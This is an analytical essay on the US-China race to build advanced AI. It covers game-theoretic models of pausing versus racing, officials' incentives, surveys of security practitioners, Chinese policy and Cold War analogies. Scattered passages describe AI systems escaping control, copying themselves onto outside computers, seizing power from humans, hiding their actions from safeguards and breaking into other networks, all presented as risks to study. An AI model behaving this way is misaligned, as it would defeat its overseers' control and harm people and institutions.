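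Between those two costs, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. The risk of catastrophe is about 6%, compared with 15% if both raced. But the frontrunner gives up much of its lead, which its leaders may not tolerate for long.

The laggard's beliefs can therefore decide whether both states pause. If the frontrunner puts the cost of catastrophe at 2 and the laggard puts it at 4, both pause. If these values are swapped, only the frontrunner pauses, even though the average is the same. An incident that frightened Washington but not Beijing could make the United States more cautious while China raced.

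Reassurance wouldn't help in that case, because the laggard would race even if it were certain that the frontrunner had stopped. With these settings, the trust dilemma disappears once the lead is above about 0.13. Diplomacy that builds confidence is most useful between near equals. With a larger gap, the laggard will stop racing only if it becomes more worried about catastrophe or less worried about losing.

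Nobody knows where the United States and China fall on this scale. A lead of 0.2 means an 88% chance of winning, but there is no accepted way to convert a lead of several months in released models, or a much larger lead in computing capacity, into a chance of winning.

### How far to trust the thresholds

Roussel and colleagues chose the 15% risk based on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on the scale of extinction or a permanent loss of control, while median forecasts for extinction itself were often around 5%. Those surveys covered advanced AI in general and didn't measure how much danger a government adds by racing instead of pausing.

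The model also uses one number for both the danger of racing and the speed it brings, so a more dangerous race is automatically a faster one. Separating the two greatly changes how high the perceived cost of catastrophe must be for a mutual pause to be stable. If racing brought equal rivals the same speed as before but carried a 5% risk, the threshold would rise from 1.6 to 6.8. With a 30% risk, it would fall to 0.3.

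The probability of a catastrophe thus matters as much as its severity. Examples of danger probably influence governments mainly by raising their estimate of that probability. A government that sees an AI system escape its developers' control learns little about how bad extinction would be, but it may decide that losing control is more likely than it thought.

A pause in the model is also milder than the moratorium that Roussel and colleagues want to defend. When both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence and wins, but with full precautions. Under a moratorium, neither would win. If a state valued that outcome no more than a safe defeat, the threshold for equal rivals would rise from 1.6 to about 5.7. A government content with the world as it is would value a halt more highly and need less persuading.

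Roussel and colleagues treat *C* as an objective value that both states share, although their case for optimism is about perceptions. They acknowledge this and leave differences in the states' beliefs, multi-round races, and domestic politics to future work.

Most of the evidence cited for a rising perceived cost of catastrophe comes from 2023 and 2024. More than 30,000 people signed a March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In polls, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction, and 61% of Americans thought it posed risks to humanity. President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI, and several governments founded AI safety institutes.

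This shows that people were worried, but *C* is the ratio of the cost of catastrophe to the value of winning, and the value of winning may have risen too. By July 2025, the White House had put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI plan. An impressive new AI system can make leaders both more afraid of AI and more eager to have it. Most of the evidence also comes from Western countries, while according to the model, the laggard may be harder to persuade.

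Even specialists may have no clear estimate for leaders to adopt. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes an October 2026 working group on when AI developers should let an AI system design a better successor, which then designs a better one, and so on. Its members suggested conditions that ranged from fixing weak cybersecurity to preventing AI from taking over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer concluded that some members imagined an AI that was much better at hacking and mathematics, while others imagined something people couldn't understand at all.

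### Whether holding back reduces the danger

A simpler model also produces a threshold. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, let two countries choose between a baseline and an accelerated path to AGI. The country that gets there first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If only one accelerates, the other still comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* when AGI arrives. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

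(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone. If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, the gain is 2. A cost below 2 makes the race a prisoner's dilemma, and a cost above 2 makes mutual restraint stable.

A mutual race also remains stable, however high the cost. Both countries incur *c* as soon as one accelerates, so a country that holds back alone still incurs it and is more likely to lose. In this model, fear of catastrophe can never justify pausing alone. The two countries have to pause together, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasize both a shared view of the risks and ways to check compliance.

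They also consider a race of many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Cooperation can then survive even if the perceived cost of catastrophe is too low to sustain it in the one-round game. In the example above, with a cost of 1 and each country sticking to its choice until AGI arrives, a 10% chance of AGI per round leaves mutual restraint stable as long as a country earns at least 0.11 more per round from careful development than from accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, it must earn at least 1 more per round. Cooperation therefore becomes harder as AGI seems closer, unless the perceived cost rises too.

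*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* goes further and concludes that warning shots will not slow a race that has already begun. A catastrophe harms a state equally whether it leads or follows, so greater expected harm makes the race worse for everyone without slowing it. The paper proposes either making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage or sharing the prize. No court could enforce liability against a superpower, but states could negotiate how to share the prize.

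These models differ on whether one state's restraint makes the world safer. In Roussel and colleagues' model it does, because a careful state might win and the danger comes only from the winner. Between equals, pausing alone reduces the risk only slightly, so it is justified only if the cost of catastrophe is enormous. For a frontrunner with a lead of 0.2, pausing reduces the risk much more, so a modest cost is enough. Conitzer likewise finds that starting self-improvement can be a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, depending on how large the risk is and whether the two sides' risks add up. If the risks add up, a state that holds back removes its own share of the danger even when its rival goes ahead.

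The bleak result fits a final sprint, when each side expects the other to deploy within weeks and can do nothing about it. It fits less well in a rivalry lasting years, where the United States and China can observe each other's released models, respond to them and bargain. Fear of catastrophe could then push them toward cooperation, though probably less as the end of the race seems to get closer.

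### Whether winning is decisive

The thresholds fall when the winner's advantage is smaller, so it matters whether the first state to build AGI could dominate the rest. *Against racing to AGI* gives several reasons to doubt that it could. If AI improves in many small steps, the leader may need to be many steps ahead before its rival is helpless. Military power also depends on making weapons in large numbers, which better software doesn't immediately provide. Spies may steal the leading model, or a rival may copy its abilities by training on its outputs. A state that expects to lose could sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

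Rapid self-improvement might still turn a short lead into a decisive one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that such rapid progress also makes it more likely that no government controls the result. The paper notes a similar disagreement over nuclear weapons: some analysts fear that AI could find submarines and mobile missiles and so remove a rival's ability to retaliate, while the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence.

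*Against racing to AGI* expresses the argument as payoffs, starting with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, racing alone is worth 4, a mutual race is worth 2 and being left behind is worth 0. The dangers of a race cut the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, which leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma. Doubts that racing alone would bring dominance then cut its value from 4 to 3, so it is no longer worth more than mutual restraint. Finally, the benefits of working together raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, and the game becomes a trust dilemma.

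The numbers only rank the outcomes, but the order of the steps shows that fear of what happens when both sides race isn't enough to make restraint stable. A government also has to believe that racing alone would endanger it, or that victory would be worth less than it seems.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) starts from the opposite assumption, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and argues that this advantage would also make a race dangerous. A nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. If spies could steal the technology, the rival could keep up and erase the lead; otherwise, an attack might be its only option. An AI able to defeat every army would also be the worst kind to lose control of, and the few people who controlled it could overthrow their own government.

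Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma and illustrate it with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for being left behind. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same, so even poor verification might be enough. But they chose the numbers themselves and take no position on how likely loss of control is. Their argument shows that racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit, but not that governments would value mutual restraint five times as highly as racing alone.

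### The case for racing

Many people who favour racing accept that AI could be catastrophic but think losing the race could be just as bad. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that in a race with China "the free world's very survival will be at stake". An authoritarian government with unbeatable AI could abolish elections everywhere and watch everyone, and its rule, like extinction, might be permanent.

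Other arguments also favor speed. Safe AGI could cure diseases, so delay would mean more deaths. Safety researchers may need advanced models to study and to help with their work. A large lead could also give the United States time to slow down later, when the danger is greatest. Roussel and colleagues' model partly supports this last argument, since a lead of 0.2 lowers the perceived cost of catastrophe at which the frontrunner will pause alone, from 8.9 to 1.4. But the same lead raises the laggard's threshold for joining a pause from 1.6 to 3.6.

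Supporters of racing also doubt that China would stop. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which pointed out that the head of China's Alibaba had announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Rendall and colleagues, writing a year later, still thought that China did not appear determined to race for superintelligence. A company's plan is weak evidence of its government's intentions, but an American president could reasonably hesitate to count on the two being different.

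Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a government could rationally choose to build superintelligence despite the danger. Suppose the US government sees a 10% chance of losing control if it goes ahead. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If it thinks those two outcomes are equally bad, it will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. But this choice depends on what it expects China to do. If an agreement cut the 20% to below 10%, it would hold back.

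In Roussel and colleagues' model, *C* measures how much worse a catastrophe is than a defeat when *W* is 1. A government that thinks the two are equally bad has a *C* of 0, however much it dreads both, and will race against an equal rival even if that rival pauses. More evidence that a catastrophe would be terrible won't change its decision. Evidence that racing is riskier could, but if the speed advantage stayed the same, the risk would have to rise from 15% to about 39%.

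That result depends on somebody winning after a mutual pause. If both states stop and nobody builds superintelligence, there is no defeat to fear. A 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, models a halt of this kind. Nobody building is worth 0, and a state that builds alone gets either a safe win or doom. Mutual restraint is stable if

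probability of doom > value of winning / (value of winning + cost of doom)

If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning the AI race would be good, racing is not worth the risk when the chance of catastrophe is above 10%. One reader objected that winning might be as good as a catastrophe would be bad, for example to a leader who hoped AI would greatly extend human life. The chance of catastrophe would then have to be above 50% to make racing not worth the risk.

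The formula leaves out how bad losing would be, because a state can't lose to a rival that has stopped. But the worse losing would be, the surer a state must be that its rival has stopped. Suppose the chance of doom is 20% and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a state should hold back when it is at least 44% sure that its rival has stopped. If losing is as bad as doom, it has to be 80% sure. A state that fears an authoritarian victory therefore has good reason to demand stronger proof that its rival has stopped, but that fear is a poor reason to race once the rival really has.

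## What leaders and security officials are rewarded for

The models discussed so far treat each state as a single player. But presidents, agency heads and legislators have their own jobs and budgets to protect, and their interests can conflict with the country's. A government could therefore keep racing even if most of its officials thought the danger justified slowing down.

### Games inside the American government

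Politicians answer to voters within a few years. House members face re-election every two years, and a president can win only two four-year terms. A new data centre can open in that time, but voters never see a catastrophe that careful policy prevented. Lawmakers raised both the risk of catastrophe and the wish to attract AI companies at a House roundtable in April 2026, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news article on Representative Dave Min's website. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether, in the AI race, "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asked what congressional districts should do to attract AI companies.

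Agencies compete for money and influence, so their staff tend to do what their leaders measure. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered the US military to become "AI-first". Under the Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), officials rank projects by speed and impact, and future funding depends mainly on how much people use an AI system and how much it helps their missions. The department wants to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release. A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute, and Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where he wanted obstacles removed. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is how reliably AI does what people intend). The unclassified text includes no targets for avoiding accidents.

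Daily users of the department's main AI platform grew from 80,000 at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. The Navy has since adopted Hegseth's judgment about speed and alignment in its own strategy.

Hegseth was pushing against a habit of caution. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked national security practitioners what held back military AI. Many blamed slow purchasing and a fear of failure, and one wrote that "risk tolerance is almost zero for programmatic failure". These officials feared failed programmes rather than catastrophe, but they were responding to the mistakes their superiors punished. A later secretary could reward careful testing in the same way that Hegseth rewarded speed.

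Companies also shape what officials want, partly because officials get much of their information from them. Respondents to the same survey complained that the government lacked the expertise to check companies' claims. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), Senate subcommittee testimony by Anthropic's head of national security, calls access to advanced chips the most important controllable factor that could let China catch up. Nvidia wants to sell China more chips, but it also presents its preferred policy as the way to keep America ahead. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) recounts that six months after the testimony, Anthropic said it would probably be good to slow AI development if that were possible. Officials can therefore hear arguments for both a bigger lead and a slowdown from the same company.

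### Who gets the blame

Officials who let a rival get ahead have to answer for it because everyone can see the loss. If they prevent a catastrophe, they have no visible result to point to, and critics may say the danger was never real.

Suppose an official with two years left in office must decide whether the country keeps racing a rival or slows down. If the rival takes the lead, it will do so within those two years, while the danger of a catastrophe is spread evenly over ten. The country loses 50 if the rival takes the lead and 1,000 if there is a catastrophe. The official loses 10, in career and reputation, from either event, but only if it happens in those two years.

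| | Keep racing | Slow down |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance that the rival takes the lead** | 10% | 40% |
| **Chance of catastrophe within ten years** | 5% | 3% |
| **Country's expected loss** | 55 | 50 |
| **Chance of catastrophe within two years** | 1% | 0.6% |
| **Official's expected loss** | 1.1 | 4.06 |

The country should slow down, but the official does better by racing. Both calculations use the same probabilities, so the official isn't underestimating the danger. Stronger evidence of the danger wouldn't change the official's incentive. Even if racing guaranteed a catastrophe within ten years and slowing down ruled one out, the official would expect to lose less by racing (3) than by slowing down (4).

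The result changes if the catastrophe would also kill the official, because leaving office offers no protection. With the probabilities in the table, the official should then slow down if dying would be at least 15 times as bad as losing the job, which many people would say it is. Lopsided blame therefore distorts decisions most when the disaster would mainly hurt other people. For a danger such as extinction, the bigger obstacle may be that officials don't believe in it.

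The US federal government spends between two and 15 times as much on disaster relief as on prevention, although a dollar of prevention saves about $15 in later damage, according to earlier estimates cited in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024). Past election results suggest that voters reward politicians for relief but not for prevention. Gailmard and Patty (2019) show in *Preventing Prevention* that even rational voters could behave this way. In their model, voters can't be sure of a politician's motives, so they re-elect leaders they know spend too little on prevention and would punish any who spent more.

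Gilens and colleagues dispute that voters are to blame. In two large national surveys, most Americans preferred prevention to relief and supported it even if it meant higher taxes or cuts elsewhere. Ballot measures on prevention also passed as often as other measures. Gilens and colleagues cite research showing that state legislators wrongly think their constituents care more about relief. Politicians may therefore underestimate the credit they could earn, as long as voters hear about what they did. But voters know what this money is for because they have seen floods and epidemics. They have never seen an AI catastrophe, and preventing one might visibly put China ahead.

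### Why security agencies want what they fear

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because it was so good at finding software flaws. The National Security Agency (NSA) was soon using it for hacking, according to Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking*. In June, the Financial Times reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA. Goldstein describes their work as offensive operations, but the story relied on anonymous sources, and Small Wars Journal's *NSA Embeds Anthropic Engineers for AI Cyber Ops* (2026) treats the use of Mythos in attacks as unconfirmed.

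Other parts of the government were treating Anthropic as a danger. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. The government wanted the capability and also control over who else had it and on what terms.

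The practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues were similarly torn. Of the 42 who answered questions on cybersecurity, 90% rated AI's ability to find and exploit software flaws a high or critical risk. But when all respondents chose the areas where AI could most help national security, 78% picked cybersecurity and defence, more than any other option.

Security officials also worry about AI that refuses to do what they want. At the House roundtable, John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that a model's moral judgment might stop American forces from taking lethal action. Hegseth's strategy requires new AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". An official who thinks controlling AI mainly means getting it to obey may see a company's safety limits as part of the problem.

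Both countries' agencies have reason to keep these tools. CSIS notes that the Trump administration's cyber strategy stresses deterrence through offensive operations, while Chinese state hackers have placed themselves inside American energy, water and communications networks. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required technology companies to report newly discovered flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. In a 2023 Atlantic Council report, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how those reports can reach the Ministry of State Security, which runs hacking operations. A demonstration that AI can break into well-defended systems may therefore both frighten a security agency and make it want the AI more.

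### What American officials believe

Researchers have surveyed officials about AI far less often than they have surveyed the public or AI experts. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) identifies only one earlier survey of American policymakers on the subject, which asked 690 local officials mainly about adopting technologies such as self-driving cars.

The survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues provides much more direct evidence about the people who handle national security. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 of the 350 people invited completed it. Of the respondents, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. They included retired generals and former senior staff of the National Security Council.

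| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Probability that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33%; middle half of answers from 15% to 75% |
| Probability that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050 | 26% of respondents said 10% or more |
| Risk of catastrophe that society should accept for the benefits of AI leadership | 35% said below 1%; 26% said 5% or more; 24% were too unsure to say |
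| Speed or safety in AI development | 38% balanced; 32% leaned towards safety; 29% leaned towards speed |
| Whether the US should pursue arms control for AI-enabled weapons | 61% yes; 10% no; 17% unsure |

"Outside human control" could mean anything from an AI system that escapes a test to one that takes over a country. Most respondents thought a catastrophe was much less likely than a loss of control, so many of them probably had in mind a loss of control less severe than a catastrophe.

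Of the 56 people who gave usable answers about both the risk of catastrophe and the level of risk they find acceptable, about 25 put the risk clearly above their limit, and another nine chose the same range for both. Together they make up 31% of everyone surveyed. In the survey's foreword, the retired general Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner, who heads the institute behind the survey, write that a majority already put the risk at or above the level they find acceptable, which is true only among those 56 people.

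Respondents worried more about adversaries than about losing control of AI. Asked for the top three AI threats to national security, 72% included misuse by adversaries, while 39% included people gradually handing over decisions to AI. Respondents also had more faith in technical measures than in diplomacy. Over 70% thought testing was effective against catastrophic risks, while 44% thought international coordination was.

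The sample in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) may overstate concern about AI. The researchers recruited people through professional networks, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the project. Many respondents had left government and no longer risked their jobs by slowing anything down. Mauro notes that the survey opened just after the Mythos announcement and closed just before OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems. The survey also wasn't an experiment, so it can't show whether evidence of danger changes officials' minds, let alone their decisions.

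Believing that AI will be very powerful doesn't necessarily make a politician want to slow it down. Members of Congress have voters to please when they speak in public. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a LessWrong post from January 2026, used one AI model to research every member's statements and another to score them. The method is noisy, and it found no substantial quotes from 151 members. It identified about 20 who took AGI seriously, and about a third of those were mainly or only worried about losing to China. Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, thought humanity might have been better off without AI, but added that "the cat's out of the bag and it is definitely a race".

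### What China's leaders want

Xi Jinping faces no election and, since 2018, no limit on his terms as president. That lets him plan further ahead than an American president can, but he still has to keep the party's support, and a party congress is due in 2027. The party bases its claim to rule on order, rising living standards and national strength. It therefore has reason to restrain AI to preserve order, but also to develop it quickly for the sake of growth and strength.

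China's AI rules put political control first. Under interim measures from 2023, AI services open to the Chinese public must uphold "core socialist values", and those that could sway public opinion need a security assessment. The government therefore already has the power to hold back AI products and is used to doing so. However, the measures exempt research and systems that companies don't offer to the public, where a dangerous new capability would probably appear first.

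China's official plans also mention broader dangers. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI safety, and in February 2025 the national emergency plan listed AI among the risks to prepare for, along with cyberattacks and epidemics. A 2024 framework from a Chinese standards committee covers loss of control, describing a future AI that might copy itself, acquire resources and try to seize power from humans. By contrast, when an MP asked in February 2026 whether Britain's next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios, the minister made no commitment. AI was in the register only as a chronic risk, according to the exchange in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

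It is easy to read too much into these Chinese documents. The word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a plan for AI *anquan* may be about censorship, hacking or runaway systems. Naming a risk in an emergency plan also requires much less sacrifice than delaying a model.

A 2017 plan also set an official goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In August 2025 the government called for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Targets like these reward local officials for spreading AI, much as Hegseth's measures reward American officers for using it. The armed forces benefit too. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs. China's Diffusion Model* (2026) describes how state-directed projects, competitions and contracts turn civilian AI into military capability.

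In an April 2025 speech to the Politburo, Xi called for China both to catch up in AI and to prepare for its risks. In his Senate testimony, Chhabra quoted Xi's call to "face up to the gap" with the leaders and "firmly seize the initiative". He did not mention that Xi also warned of unprecedented risks and called for early-warning and emergency response systems, according to the official Chinese summary of the speech.

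Blame works differently for lower-ranking Chinese officials than in the American example. A serious accident can cost them a promotion whatever else they have achieved, so they have a strong reason to prevent accidents but also to hide them. In January 2020 the mayor of Wuhan said on state television that he had needed permission from above to release information about the new coronavirus. If officials treated an AI near miss the same way, the leaders in Beijing might not learn about it until it was too late to use as a warning.

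China has reportedly restricted purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips. The Communist Party seems to have put independence from American suppliers ahead of faster AI progress in the short term.

Outsiders don't know how Xi weighs these aims, how likely he thinks a catastrophe is, what his military tells him about AI, or whether he would accept second place in return for safety. The Politburo meets in secret and publishes edited summaries, and there is no public survey of Chinese security officials like the American one. Goldstein thinks China's interest in safeguards is largely an attempt to weaken America's advantage. He may be right, but he offers no inside evidence. Plans written for Chinese officials are better evidence of real concern than speeches to foreigners, because officials are supposed to carry out the plans.

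### What could change the rewards

Officials would be more careful if they expected to be held responsible for a disaster. American law largely protects them from lawsuits over policy judgments, so the pressure would have to come from inquiries, elections and the risk of losing their careers. Requiring a named official to certify in writing that a system is safe to deploy could strengthen that pressure. But in the example above, even severe punishment would do little if most of the danger came after the official left office.

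Governments can also change how much companies gain from safety, and therefore what their lobbyists ask for. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) recommends that governments encourage insurance for AI risks and use their purchases to create demand for safe systems. The Pentagon currently uses its purchases to demand speed.

Many voters worry about AI, but few treat it as a priority. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) found that 86% of 1,007 likely voters surveyed in June 2026 wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (The Argument, 2026) found that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed around the same time thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues. Politicians can ignore this concern without losing many votes, unless something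 makes it more urgent.

Credible experts inside government can make caution safer for a leader's career. A president who delays a system because government testers found a serious flaw can point to their report if critics complain. Respondents in Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' study thought the United States had too little independent testing capacity, and said there was no process for turning a warning sign into a decision. Politicians' own expertise may also affect whether they take the danger seriously. Three of the members of Congress whom *What Washington Says About AGI* rates as strongest on AI safety have technical backgrounds, although three is too few to prove much.

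Ready-made policies make it easier for politicians to act. From December 2024, the campaign group ControlAI briefed British parliamentarians one at a time and asked each to support a prepared statement calling for binding rules on the most powerful AI. It reported 125 signatories by May 2026, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Politicians give up little by signing a statement, so the number is better evidence that they will express concern than that they will make sacrifices to act on it.

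American legislators have begun to write limits into law. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, members of Congress introduced several bills on military AI. In July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a ban on letting AI decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but left out a proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting. The ban required little change from the armed forces, because policy already kept AI out of launch decisions. Two-thirds of Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' respondents also wanted a ban on autonomous cyber operations. That ban could take away a tool that intelligence agencies want to use.

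## Which examples of risk change policy, and in which direction

An AI incident can make officials more cautious or lead them to speed up. It favours restraint if it shows that AI is dangerous to its owner, and racing if it shows that AI is powerful against others. Many incidents show both. Governments faced the same mixture with rockets, nuclear weapons and reactors.

### Warning shots and other kinds of evidence

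A warning shot is an event that does limited harm, or nearly does harm, and shows that a much larger harm is possible. A near miss, in which luck or a safeguard prevents harm, is a warning shot only if it points to a far greater danger. A self-driving car braking just in time is a near miss but not a warning shot, because people wouldn't see it as a sign of catastrophe. If an AI model copied itself onto outside computers and its developers caught it an hour later, that would be both a near miss and a warning shot.

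Officials also hear about laboratory demonstrations, scenario exercises and forecasts. Each kind of evidence can convince a sceptic of something different.

| Kind of evidence | What it can prove to a sceptical official | What the sceptic can still say |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning shot that does harm** | The danger exists outside the laboratory, and existing safeguards failed | A fix will stop it happening again, and a bigger disaster is speculation |
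| **Near miss** | The chain of events that leads to disaster can start | The safeguards worked |
| **Laboratory demonstration** | A system is capable of the behaviour under some conditions | Researchers set up the conditions to get that result |
| **Scenario exercise** | The government lacks plans or tools that it would need | Somebody invented the crisis |
| **Forecast** | Informed people take the danger seriously | Nothing has happened yet, and experts disagree |

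Governments could decide in advance which signs would make them act. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) propose borrowing "indications and warning", which intelligence agencies use to spot an attack before it comes, and they sort signs of lost control into five levels of severity. Verma explains in the Institute for Security and Technology's *An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”* (2026) that the main dividing line is whether people can still reverse what is happening. They can at level 3, but at level 4 the system may be hiding its actions and working against its safeguards. A scale like this could stop officials from getting used to a series of small incidents, but somebody has to decide which level applies, and people who want to keep racing have a reason to choose a low one.

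### Danger to the owner, power over others

In Roussel and colleagues' model, evidence of danger raises the perceived cost of catastrophe, *C*, while evidence of power raises the winner's advantage, *W*. An incident that raises both can make rivals less willing to hold back even though they are more afraid.

Suppose two equal rivals put *C* at 1 and *W* at 0.7. Neither gains by breaking a mutual pause, because *C* is above the threshold of about 0.8. Then an AI system accidentally breaks into a well-defended military network. Both governments raise *C* to 1.4, but they also see how useful such a system would be and raise *W* to 1. This raises the threshold to about 1.6, which is above *C*, so each government now does better by racing while the other pauses.

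How a government responds also depends on whose AI failed. If a Chinese model escaped from a Chinese laboratory, Beijing might conclude that its models were unsafe, while Washington might conclude only that China was careless. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* shows how believing a rival is more careless could speed up a race. Suppose a government thinks its own AI would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe and its rival's would carry a 20% risk. If it expects one of them to deploy soon, it can halve the risk by going first. The worse it thinks a catastrophe would be, the more reason it has to do so.

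### Sputnik, 1957

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. The satellite harmed nobody, but a rocket that could reach orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Many Americans took the launch as proof that the Soviets had a working intercontinental missile, according to a NASA history. Senator Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, said the Soviets now had "the ultimate weapon".

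President Eisenhower saw an advantage in Sputnik because no country had protested when it flew overhead, which made it easier for the United States to fly spy satellites later. On 9 October he told reporters that the Soviets had "put one small ball in the air". His calm backfired, and critics said he was out of touch. Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, saw Sputnik as an issue that could help the country, his party and his own career. An aide recalled that Johnson began planning a Senate inquiry on the night of the launch.

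The alarm led to new laws and more funding for science. Congress began hearings on space in November and created a civilian space agency in 1958, as NASA recounts. By 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled.

There is good evidence that Sputnik caused one of these changes, the National Defense Education Act of 1958. The bill's sponsors already wanted federal money for education, which opponents had resisted for decades, and Sputnik helped them get the votes. On the day Sputnik first orbited the earth, the Senate committee clerk Stewart McClure sent his chairman a memo about it, according to a Senate history page quoted in STS Infrastructures' *Sputnik Spurs Passage of the National Defense Education Act*. According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, McClure's idea was to promote an education bill as a defence measure. In WHYY's *Why Sputnik’s signal still reverberates in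 U.S. classrooms*, an aide to Carl Elliott, the bill's sponsor in the House, remembered Elliott saying, "This is our chance to do something."

The race was under way before Sputnik. The Soviets had tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, and the United States had missile and satellite programmes. But the launch made Soviet progress visible to everyone at once, and Eisenhower's opponents gained politically by treating it as a defeat.

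The launch of Sputnik also indirectly helped the cause of restraint. It brought scientists into the Oval Office, as Rigden (2007) describes in *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik*. Eisenhower's science advisers then became the centre of support for ending nuclear tests, against the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, according to Time. One of their arguments was that a halt would preserve the American technical lead. In August 1958 Eisenhower announced that American tests would stop at the end of October and invited the Soviet Union to talks in Geneva, as Time's *A Test-Ban Primer* records.

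### The Cuban missile crisis, 1962

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Both leaders learned from the crisis that they could lose control of events and die as a result.

The clearest result of the Cuban missile crisis was the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments agreed in June 1963 to set up. It addressed the delays during the crisis, when messages between the leaders had taken hours to arrive. On 5 August the two governments and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and underground explosions that spread fallout beyond the tester's borders, according to Teaching American History's *Limited Test Ban Treaty*.

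The Cuban missile crisis only partly explains the test ban, since the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating since 1958. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, thought the crisis mattered a good deal, and his book *Kennedy, Khrushchev, and the Test Ban* traces the trust between the two leaders to its peaceful end. But people had feared fallout for years, especially after an American test in 1954 caused what the Nuclear Museum calls the worst radiological disaster in US history. Kennedy also wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading, above all to China, while Khrushchev was quarrelling with Beijing. The crisis probably affected the treaty's timing more than its content.

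The treaty did little to slow the arms race. Washington and Moscow couldn't agree on inspections for a ban on all tests, so they left underground testing legal. The National Security Archive argues that this helped both sides develop new weapons by making underground tests routine.

The crisis gave both sides a reason to avoid war, but it also gave the Soviet Union, the weaker side, a reason to arm. Soviet leaders had learned that a country with fewer nuclear weapons could be made to back down. The Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again. The Soviet Union built up its missile forces through the rest of the decade, although it had planned some of that expansion before the crisis.

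### The war scare and "The Day After", 1983

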